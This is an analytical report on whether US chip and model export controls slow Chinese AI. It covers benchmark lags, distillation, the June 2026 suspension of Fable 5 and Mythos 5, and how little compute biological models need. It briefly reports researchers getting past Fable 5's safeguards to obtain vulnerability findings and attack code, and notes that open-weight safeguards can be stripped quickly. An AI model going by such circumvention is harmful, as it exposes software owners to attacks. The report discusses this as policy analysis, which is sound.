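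Measuring the gap by the age of the American model that a Chinese model matches can also hide a recent leap. GLM-5.2 matched an American model from February 2026, which put it four months behind. Two models from that April showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2's lag would have been four months however large those jumps were, but Kimi K3's poor results on the hardest attacks suggest they were large.

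Open-weight models are also an imperfect stand-in for Chinese ones. Woodward and Rogoyski note that American companies such as Meta pioneered open-weight releases and that Chinese companies now lead in them. The three-month average for 2023 to 2025 therefore partly reflects American developers, who could buy any chip they wanted. This may be why it is much shorter than the seven-month average for Chinese models. Some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are closed, so the open-weight figures exclude them.

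The choice of benchmarks matters at least as much. DeepSeek's V4 model was about two months behind on the results that DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind on CAISI's wider set, which included unpublished tests. Developers can tune their models to public benchmarks, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, estimates that public benchmarks make the gap look almost half its real size. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind on an index of mostly well-known tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a more unusual test, in which models reason about photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly.

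Some errors make Chinese models look worse than they are. Evaluators often run open-weight models through other companies' servers to keep their questions secret, and poor hosting may lower the scores, according to the LessWrong post. CAISI avoided this problem by running the weights itself. AISI says it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly because it did not adjust its methods to get the most out of them.

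The cyber evaluations of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 compared them with American models that had some safeguards switched off, because the evaluators wanted to measure maximum ability. The public versions of the American models block some cyber requests, while the Chinese models mostly complied with them. The gap between what ordinary users can do with each may therefore be smaller than the measured gap.

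### Distillation

Distillation makes the lag harder to interpret, because a Chinese model may be close behind American models even if its developer lacks the chips to reach the same level on its own. If American developers stopped Chinese developers from distilling their models, the lag could grow without any change in the supply of chips.

Nobody has measured how much distillation contributes. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 may be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. The claim is unproven, and Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, did not respond to Axios. GPT-5.5 came out less than eight weeks before GLM-5.2, so Z.ai would have had time to copy some skills late in training but probably not to build the whole model that way. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi calls that model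 "somewhat distilled" and guesses that it was six months behind American models overall. He thinks it was closer in the later stages of training, where developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason, and further behind in the initial training on huge amounts of text. If he is right, Chinese developers lag most in the stage that has traditionally used the most compute.

Distillation might also explain why the gap varies between tasks. In the title of *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, The Decoder suggests distillation as a reason for the model's weak cyber results. American developers block many requests for help with cyberattacks, so anyone who trains on their models' answers will get few good examples of these skills. But having too little compute to teach the skills directly would produce the same pattern.

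### Training with less hardware

DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia's H800, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026). The 2022 export rule allowed this weakened chip, and the United States did not ban it until October 2023. DeepSeek's success therefore shows what a skilled company could do with the chips the rule allowed, but it is weak evidence that developers can do without American chips.

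The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of the compute used to train each model, in units of a trillion trillion operations. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 21 | 126.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 3.3 | 133.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 | 145.8 |
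| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the compute. It scored 22 points higher than GPT-4 with little more than a quarter of the compute. Efficient methods have made up for a large shortfall in computing power.

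The Chinese training runs in the table also grew surprisingly little. Estimated compute rose by only 27 percent between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which came out almost a year apart. A shortage of chips could explain this, but developers of open-weight models may also prefer to keep them small enough for other people to run. OpenAI had plenty of chips, and its training run for gpt-oss-120b was the same size. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for the closed Qwen3-Max is 15 units, so at least one Chinese company could train on a larger scale when it chose to.

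In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 performed much like GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent, GPT-5.4 mini 41 percent and GPT-5.5 78 percent. On a set of difficult hacking puzzles, DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.4 mini both scored 32 percent, while GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent. All three did well in mathematics. DeepSeek V4 therefore has the strengths and weaknesses of a model built on a smaller budget, though the scores can't show whether export controls set that budget.

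The gap could also exist because Chinese developers have less money to spend on compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls Chinese and open-weight developers "compute-poor" and notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Z.ai and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, combined. At the growth rates in the earlier worked example, a tenfold compute shortage produces a lag of about ten months. That is longer than the lag CAISI measured, so the shortage could explain the entire lag. But Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, according to CAISI, so the company could not have come close to Anthropic's spending even without export controls.

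Money may soon be less of a constraint. Investors valued Z.ai at $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 and at $65 billion in July. A company that can raise money at that valuation could buy many more chips if they were on sale. If its training runs stay small, a lack of money will be a much less convincing explanation.

Chinese chips only partly make up for the lack of Western ones. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. They can still train on Chinese chips, at a higher cost. DeepSeek's plan to train its next main model on Huawei chips will show how serious these problems are for a very capable team.

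### Serving customers and releasing on time

Benchmark scores don't show whether a company has enough chips to serve its customers, because evaluators often run the models on their own hardware. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 on Nvidia's H200 and the newer Blackwell chips, which very few Chinese companies could buy legally.

Prices offer some evidence, since a company that is short of capacity has a reason to charge more. DeepSeek doesn't seem to be doing so. CAISI found its V4 Pro model cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. A long simulated attack that cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.6 would have cost $1.19 with DeepSeek's model at advertised prices. Kimi K3 has a much smaller price advantage. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, put its average cost at $0.94 per task, close to the $1.04 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Low prices don't prove that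 a company has plenty of chips, since its model may be efficient, or it may limit use and accept losses to win customers.

Speed is a more direct sign of a chip shortage. On another Artificial Analysis benchmark, Moonshot's Kimi K3 took about 2.5 times as long per task as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis attributes this partly to the slowness of Moonshot's own service and partly to the model's long answers and the many steps it takes. The result is consistent with a chip shortage at Moonshot, though a large new model can be slow for other reasons.

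Release dates show no obvious disruption, but they are poor evidence that export controls caused no delay. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, Kimi K2.6 in April and Kimi K3 in July, at intervals of 82, 83 and 87 days. Hardly any of the H200s that Washington approved reached China in this period. However, a company that releases whatever is ready every three months can keep to that schedule with fewer chips by releasing weaker models than it otherwise would.

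### What programmers did after four US policy changes

Jin and colleagues tested whether US restrictions pushed Chinese programmers towards open AI. They counted forks (personal copies of a project) on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They followed activity for five weeks around four dates: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, the chip controls of October 2022 and October 2023, and the revision of December 2024.

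Weekly forks of projects related to large language models rose by 0.143 per project in the series that the study associates with China, or about one extra fork a week for every seven projects. They rose by 0.012 in the American series. The researchers measured how much the gap between the two series changed for these projects, then subtracted the change for projects unrelated to language models. This should remove general shifts in activity in either country. The difference was largest around the dates when export controls directly restricted access to advanced computing.

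The weakest part of the study is how it identifies nationality. It assigns forks made before an evening cut-off to China and later ones to the United States. GitHub's public records use Universal Time. If the study does too, its Chinese series covers three-quarters of the day and includes forks made by programmers in India and Europe, and by Americans in the morning.

Some of the dates are also problematic. The CHIPS Act mainly subsidised American chipmaking and was not an export control. The baseline for the October 2022 rule is the week before it, which coincided with a Chinese national holiday, when many programmers are away. The comparison with other projects should remove much of this effect. DeepSeek's release of its V3 model 24 days after the December 2024 revision gave people another reason to copy AI projects.

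The study also found a relative rise, after the 2022 controls, in Chinese papers on ways to use less compute. However, it compares numbers of papers, not their share of all AI research. China's total output of AI papers was growing quickly, so papers on efficiency could have increased without any change in priorities.

The results suggest that Chinese interest in open AI rose around the time of the restrictions. They don't establish that the restrictions caused the rise, and Jin and colleagues call it only an association. Chinese policy had also favoured open-source software since 2015. Even if the controls did cause the increase, a fork is only a copy of code, and the study doesn't link forks to when anyone gained a capability.

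### A real constraint or an outdated policy?

Analysts who think export controls constrain Chinese developers argue that better models still depend mainly on compute, and that these developers have far too little of it. Epoch AI calls their shortage "a huge handicap". These analysts see the efficiency of Chinese models as evidence of how hard the developers have to work to stay only a few months behind American models.

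Other analysts think efficient, open models have weakened export controls. Jin and colleagues argue that the restrictions may have helped create a more resilient Chinese system, in which many developers improve and share models that run on modest hardware. They cite an estimate that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years. In November 2025, CAISI reported that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models near the top of the domestic and open-weight rankings.

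Methods that need less compute make it harder to keep China below a fixed level of capability. They are less convincing as evidence that controls have no effect on the gap between Chinese and American models, because American developers can use most of the same methods with many more chips. Greater efficiency would close the gap only if Chinese developers improved faster than American ones or if extra compute stopped helping.

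The fall in AISI's estimates from 6 to 10 months to 4 to 7 months looks like support for the view that the policy is losing its force. But as the simple model showed, a lag in months also shrinks when the whole field speeds up. A tenfold shortage of compute causes a lag of ten months if effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, and seven months if it grows fiftyfold. (Thezvi makes a similar point about Kimi K3, that it was fewer months behind but the months were "denser".)

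The gap is equally weak evidence that export controls have constrained Chinese developers. Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after the first broad chip controls, so it doesn't measure the lag before them. American developers have built every frontier model since then, so developers in unrestricted countries such as France and Japan have also been behind. Something other than export controls must explain their lag, and it probably explains part of China's.

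The two views are partly compatible. Controls could be delaying Chinese developers by a few months, in line with the rough estimate from chip requests, while efficient methods and open-weight releases still spread each capability soon after it appears. The dispute is over how much of the lag would remain if Chinese developers could buy all the chips they wanted.

### Evidence that could settle it

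If a shortage of chips is holding Chinese models back, they should lag more on tasks that benefit a lot from extra compute than on tasks that don't. DeepSeek V4's results fit this pattern, with small gaps in mathematics and large ones in hacking and long programming tasks. But the best models score close to 100 percent in mathematics, which leaves no room for a gap to appear. Some of the hardest tests are also private, so tuning to public benchmarks could produce a similar pattern. Tuning can't explain all of the results, because the hacking puzzles are public and the gap there was 39 percentage points. A proper test would use new, private and difficult tasks of both kinds, and would include American models trained with as little compute as the Chinese ones.

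Sudden changes in chip supply would be more informative, since they don't immediately change a country's talent or wealth. If hundreds of thousands of H200s reached China, the case that chip supply is a real constraint would be much stronger if the lag shrank within a year or so, and much weaker if it stayed the same. The H200 approvals could have provided this test, but most of the chips didn't arrive.

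The remote-access rule may provide another test after 17 February 2027, the deadline for existing data centres to get a licence. If BIS refuses many licences, developers that rent heavily abroad should fall further behind than those that use chips in China. Researchers could compare the two groups before and after the deadline, as economists did with the importers of 2007. But China has only a handful of leading developers, and they don't publish how much they rent. Developers that lose rented chips may also turn to distillation, so researchers would need to track the size of their training runs and the speed of their services as well as their benchmark scores.

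## What happens when access to AI models is restricted

A sudden loss of access to a model can test whether a restriction slows users down, much as a sudden change in chip supply can. If users soon find an adequate substitute, the restriction causes little delay. In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to two of the world's most capable models, and Anthropic switched both models off everywhere that evening. A longer-running case is ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not offer in China, Russia or Iran.

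### The directive of June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws.

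Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before either model could go "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

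According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic objected the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It later reported that Kimi K2.7 and several other models had found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the attack code. Anthropic wanted the restriction lifted, so its tests were not neutral. But if the results are correct, the directive could not have delayed anyone's access to the abilities described in Amazon's report.

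The government's stated concern was broader. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports Lutnick's warning that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use or divert the models. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive. S&P Global (2026) reports that he named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's original safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if officials worried mainly about Mythos 5, but the government has not published an evaluation that would confirm this.

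On 26 June, Lutnick made an exception that let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to trusted partners listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable, so for a few days the only version in use was Mythos 5, which had weaker safeguards. Officials were relying on the customer's identity instead of the model's safeguards.

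The controls ended on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* quotes Lutnick's conditions. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on the release of future models and report malicious activity. The company had also trained a new classifier, an automated filter that in over 99 percent of cases blocks the technique Amazon reported. The filter also increases the number of harmless programming requests that are blocked.

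Officials sometimes got this result without an export control. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that in the same weeks, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners at the White House's request.

### Is a model's reply an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for certain transactions. He cited two powers, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown. One covers items at risk of reaching military intelligence users in specified countries. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown sees a factual basis for the military concern but knows of no precedent for requiring licences for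 every foreign person in the world on that basis.

The procedure was also unusual. Kessler said that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, did not have to approve the letter. Members of Congress asked in their own letter of 18 June whether the Commerce Department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets out for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

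A more basic difficulty is that a customer who sends a prompt and gets an answer never receives the model. Even the January 2025 control on model weights would not have covered this customer. For a foreigner inside the United States, the rules apply only when there is a "release" of technology, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS said in 2016 that potential access is not a release.

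The government could answer that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities from its replies. The Harvard essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs, but the rules exclude object code from deemed exports. The possibility of laborious extraction therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make something a deemed export. This is a strong argument about the existing rules, though Congress could give BIS explicit authority over remote access.

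The essay also discusses law professor Alan Rozenshtein's theory that a single answer from a model might count as technology if someone needed it to develop a controlled item. This would avoid the problem of release, since the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers or items.

No court ruled on these arguments. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Kessler told Congress that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The threat of another letter may therefore influence releases even if BIS never sends one.

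### Effects on users and demand

The shutdown was a poor natural experiment. Every customer lost the models at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison, and the shutdown lasted less than three weeks. Customers could still use Anthropic's Opus 4.8, so the effect on them depended on how much better the new models were for their work.

Most reports of harm come from people with a commercial interest. In Business Standard's *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI*, the head of an Indian cybersecurity company predicted that banks and financial technology firms would need weeks instead of hours to fix software flaws, but he had not measured any delay. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few firms could have come to depend on it.

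Chinese developers quickly presented themselves as the alternative. AI Central's *Investor and Informant* reports that Z.ai, also called Zhipu, announced GLM-5.2 within 24 hours of the ban and that its shares closed up 33 percent the following Monday. Z.ai must have been working on the model for months, so the ban could have affected only when the model was announced and how it was received. The shares could have risen because of the ban, the new model or both.

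Demand for Chinese and open-weight models was already high before the directive. Fortune (2026) found that Chinese companies made the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, in the week of the directive, which took effect only that Friday evening. Using data from before the directive, Tunguz, an investor, estimated that open-weight models made up 69.1 percent of the OpenRouter volume he could classify.

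Anthropic's share of OpenRouter traffic fell by about three percentage points between the week of Fable 5's release and the end of June, while GLM-5.2's share rose from zero to almost 7 percent. But total traffic grew by about a tenth, so Anthropic's volume fell only slightly and remained higher than at the start of the month. GLM-5.2 would probably have attracted users even without the directive. OpenRouter's customers can switch models very easily, so they may have reacted more than most AI users.

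AI Central argues that the ban also hurt Chinese developers by cutting them off from answers they were using for distillation. How much they relied on Anthropic's models is unproven. Older models remained online and the newest two were unavailable for only 18 days, so the interruption probably did them little harm even if they relied on the models heavily.

### ChatGPT in countries where it was not available

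Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, studied a restriction that had been in place much longer. They looked for signs of ChatGPT in preprints, the papers scientists post online before journals publish them. Their data run to March 2024 and include about 234,000 preprints in biology and medicine and about 106,000 in physics, computing and other fields.

To detect ChatGPT use, the researchers had ChatGPT polish abstracts that scientists had written before its launch in November 2022, then trained a classifier to distinguish the polished versions from the originals. Polished abstracts overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate" and underuse others. The classifier averages the probabilities from four standard statistical methods and counts an abstract as ChatGPT-assisted if the average exceeds 50 percent.

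Bao and colleagues tested the classifier on abstracts not used in training, including 70 from papers whose authors had declared that they used AI. It was more accurate than two commercial detectors. They also ran it on preprints from before ChatGPT existed, where nearly every detection must be an error. In biology and medicine, it wrongly flagged 2.35 percent of preprints from restricted countries and 2.01 percent from the rest. In other fields, the figures were 2.77 and 4.45 percent. The difference in biology and medicine is too small to create a large excess of detected AI use in restricted countries, and the difference in other fields would make any excess look smaller.

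By August 2023, about 12.6 percent of preprints showed signs of ChatGPT use, and use was "7.7% higher" in restricted countries. The abstract doesn't specify whether this difference is relative, which would make it about one percentage point, or 7.7 percentage points, which would be more than half the average rate. Over 80 percent of the preprints from restricted countries came from China, so the result is largely about Chinese scientists.

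Before 6 February 2023, ChatGPT was the only major chatbot open to the public, and use was already higher in restricted countries, so Chinese substitutes can't explain the early gap. The restriction also delayed some scientists by less than ten weeks. OpenAI required a phone number and an internet address in a permitted country, but this evidently was not much of an obstacle.

The restriction may have reduced use even though use was higher in restricted countries, because scientists who write in a second language have more reason to want help. For example, it could have halved use in China and still left it above the level in Britain. Bao and colleagues therefore compared Asian countries where English is not an official language, and again found higher use in the restricted ones. That comparison removes part of the difference in need, but Chinese and Japanese scientists may still differ in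 their pressure to publish in English or in what they can spend on human editors.

The study shows that the restriction failed to keep use low, but not how much higher use would have been without it. Comparing use within one country before and after access changed would be more convincing. Italy banned ChatGPT for four weeks in spring 2023, and OpenAI began blocking users in China and other unsupported places more strictly in July 2024, after the study's data end. If use of ChatGPT in Chinese preprints dropped that summer while use elsewhere kept rising, the earlier restriction probably failed because it was too weak.

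Polishing an abstract takes only a few queries. A provider can much more easily notice and block a company that needs millions of answers or a developer collecting them for distillation. The study is therefore better evidence about light users than about the organisations that export controls are mainly meant to delay.

### Why published weights cannot be recalled

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening because it controlled all access to the model. A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model this way, because each download is a complete copy. A government can order the developer to take the file down and websites to stop hosting it, but existing copies keep working, and their owners can pass them on. In his model of withholding, Commey treats publication as a one-time loss of control that no later policy can reverse.

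Developers can also fix a hosted model for all its users at once, as Anthropic could with Fable 5 once it had trained its new classifier. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. Users can also strip out the safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that this takes a few dozen training examples and a few minutes. Closed models have a similar weakness when customers can retrain them, but the provider can watch for abuse and close the account. Commey notes that removable safeguards are still worth having because they can deter casual misuse.

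After a model's weights are published, governments can still restrict some of what makes them useful. Many people will use the largest open-weight models through hosting companies, which governments can regulate within their own borders. Developers can also keep later versions closed. Without updates, a downloaded copy soon falls behind when the leading models advance as fast as they did in 2026.

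Compute also limits who can use a model. Chip controls and the remote-access rule can delay the use of a model as large as Kimi K3 even after its weights are public, but they have much less effect on small models. Gomes points out that free tools let people run compressed versions of models on ordinary computers, where no cloud provider can see them. He proposes chips that can verify what they are running, but concedes that the millions of chips already in use are a problem for this idea.

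### Do restrictions push users to less safeguarded models?

Gomes argues that when governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, people move to tools that nobody monitors or to providers outside Western rules. The authorities then see less of what users do, and the danger may not fall. His evidence includes a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69 percent of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The figure combines suspicion with proof and concerns workplace bans, not export controls, so it is better evidence that restrictions push people to other tools than of how often this happens.

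Anthropic keeps Fable 5 users' data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. If a customer had replaced Fable 5 with a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 after the June directive, Anthropic could no longer have monitored that customer's use for such attempts.

The main reply is that closed models still lead on the most dangerous tasks, so an attacker who has to switch to an open model loses capability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts this with Kimi K3, which was released ten weeks later and rivalled leading American models on key benchmarks. Amodei has a commercial interest in the claim, but the British and American government tests of Kimi K3 support him on cyberattacks.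 Woodward and Rogoyski report that the strongest closed models completed the simulated attack on a company network in six or seven of ten attempts, while Kimi K3 completed it in one.

However, those tests left out the closed models' safeguards, so they mainly support keeping a model like Mythos 5 away from attackers, who have no equally good substitute. They are much weaker evidence for restricting Fable 5, the safeguarded version, which blocks many of the requests an attacker would make. Restricting Fable 5 mostly takes it away from legitimate users.

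Restrictions can also give defenders time, provided that the defenders have access themselves. Commey models a period in which selected defenders use a system before its public release. This helps only if they finish deploying their protection before the release and before sophisticated adversaries find a substitute. If both processes have constant yearly rates, the probability of success is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^−(μ + λ)τ)

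Here μ is the rate at which defenders deploy, λ is the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and τ is the length of the period in years. With Commey's illustrative λ of 0.95 and a period of six months, defenders who need six months on average to deploy succeed about 52 percent of the time, and those who need a year succeed about 32 percent of the time.

The trusted-partner exception gave about 100 American organisations such an opportunity, but Lutnick could change its terms at any time. Defenders who fear losing a model may hesitate to build their security around it, and slower deployment reduces the benefit of keeping it from others. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without their own frontier developers negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models as a fallback, which would be weaker than Mythos 5 but which no foreign government could switch off.

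## Whether chip limits hold back biological AI models

General models such as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 take a great deal of compute to train, but specialised biological AI models take far less. The largest published ones used at most a few percent of the compute used to train a leading general model, and a cluster just below the threshold in the remote-access rule could train one in about three months. Chip limits are therefore a weak way to delay specialised models, though they may matter more for general models that act as research assistants.

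### What biological models do and need

Structure-prediction models work out a molecule's three-dimensional shape from its chemical make-up. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that affects what it can do, but measuring that shape in a laboratory is slow. AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) reported in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* that the model clearly beat specialised tools in all but one category.

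Sequence models learn patterns in protein or DNA sequences, much as language models learn patterns in text. Other researchers can build on what a model has learned. For example, *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) uses the DNA model Evo 2 to look for signs of antimicrobial resistance in samples that contain many kinds of microbe.

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* surveys 1,196 models released since September 2024. Nearly half are design models, which propose new molecules for protein engineering or small-molecule design.

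All of these models need data, and laboratory measurements are scarce. *SeedFold* (2025), a report on a structure-prediction model from the Chinese company ByteDance, lists about 180,000 training samples from experiments. ByteDance enlarged the set to 26.5 million by adding structures predicted by AlphaFold 2, the openly available predecessor of AlphaFold 3. This form of distillation supplied 99 percent of the samples, though training drew on measured and predicted structures equally often.

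Researchers also have to test what the models produce. ByteDance reports that its protein-design tool had success rates of 20 to 73 percent in experiments, depending on the target, on the PyPI page for *Protenix*, its structure-prediction software. A laboratory therefore has to make and test several candidates.

### The compute behind the largest models

Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, an American research organisation, has 40 billion parameters. *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025) puts its training data at about 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA. A common approximation gives the compute:

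training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × units of training data

For Evo 2, this comes to about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The approximation is for Transformers, and Evo 2 has a different design, so the true figure may be somewhat higher or lower. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 30 times as high.

Two protein models have more parameters than Evo 2. *Computational Protein Science in the Era of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) gives 98 billion for ESM3 and 100 billion for xTrimoPGLM. But training compute also depends on the amount of data, and Epoch AI's highest estimates for biological models are around 10²⁴ FLOP, about a hundredth of a frontier training run. Its lowest are around 10¹⁷ FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in a few minutes. Epoch AI has compute estimates for only a small share of the models in its survey, but most of the others are small too, with tens of millions to a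 few billion parameters.

Suppose that a developer has 750 H100 chips, just under the 12 million TPP at which the remote-access rule applies. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Large training runs never reach the peak rate, so assume 40 percent of it:

750 × 990 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
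| Reporting threshold for biological sequence models in a 2023 US executive order | 10²³ | 4 days |
| A model about the size of Evo 2 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 11 weeks |
| GPT-5, on Epoch AI's speculative estimate | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 7 years |
| A general model with almost eight times that compute | 5 × 10²⁶ | 53 years |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. The executive order it discusses, which is no longer in force, required developers who trained a biological model with more than this amount of computing to report on their security and testing. A cluster below today's chip threshold would exceed that amount in less than a week.

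These times assume that the chips run without interruption and that the first attempt succeeds. They also leave out the experiments that developers do before the final run. If those experiments used nine times as much compute as the final run, a project on the scale of Evo 2 would take about two years. Training with 8-bit numbers could shorten all these times by up to half.

A limit of this size therefore cannot stop a competent developer from training a model as large as any biological model yet published, though it does rule out training a frontier general model. A shortage of chips can still slow biological research. A developer with only 150 H100s would need about 55 weeks for the same run, a delay of ten months, and a university group with eight would need 20 years. But 750 chips are less than one in 3,000 of the H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese developers can use. If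 a Chinese laboratory lacks them, the reason is probably its budget or its place in the queue for chips, although the controls may make both problems worse by raising prices.

Many useful models have needed less than this. *Modeling Protein Using Large-scale Pretrain Language Model* (2021) describes training two protein models, the larger with 3 billion parameters, on 480 of Nvidia's V100 chips in about three weeks. A V100 has roughly an eighth of an H100's peak speed, so that cluster was equivalent to about 60 H100s. *ProtTrans* (2020) reports using 5,616 chips at once on the American supercomputer Summit, which by the same conversion is about 700 H100s, still below the threshold.

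### Why the models are small

Biological models could be small because extra compute improves them little, or because their developers can't afford more compute. Chip controls would matter much more in the second case.

Epoch AI thinks that the availability and quality of data limit progress more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for capabilities related to misuse. ByteDance's experiments with *SeedFold* fit this view. Doubling the width of the part of the network that represents pairs of molecular units clearly improved its predictions. Doubling it again helped less, and the widest version trained at only 40 percent of the speed of the narrowest. Making the network deeper helped even less.

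The timing of the slowdown in biological models' training compute is also evidence against the controls as its cause. Villalobos and Atanasov found in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* that this compute rose quickly from 2017 to 2021 and then more slowly. The slowdown began before the first broad chip controls of October 2022, and it appears in a dataset that covers developers worldwide.

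Money does limit biological models, though. Universities produce most of them, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs millions of dollars, according to Epoch AI. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, say they tested design changes on a smaller network because training the full one was so expensive. They worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where export controls did not restrict their purchases. Academic groups in China presumably face the same problem, and it would remain if the controls ended.

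Developers could probably also get more from the compute they have. *Computational Protein Science in the Era of Large Language Models (LLMs)* notes that several studies have examined the balance between model size and data in protein language models, and all concluded that it isn't the most efficient one. A developer who chooses that balance carefully may therefore be able to match a published model with less compute than was used to train it.

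Compute could become more important for biological models. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* points out that compute strongly predicts what a chatbot can do, but says the extent to which this holds for biological tools is an open question. If automated laboratories produced much more data, larger models might become worthwhile, and chip limits would have more effect.

### How AlphaFold 3 spread

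AlphaFold 3 is a good case for studying how AI capabilities spread because its release is well documented and several groups set out to copy it. Abramson and colleagues published their paper on 8 May 2024 without the model's code, but they described the model in detail, including pseudocode, and offered a free web server for non-commercial use. GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst* reports that more than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest, partly because they could not test or reproduce the results.

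| Date | Release | Developer | Months after the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
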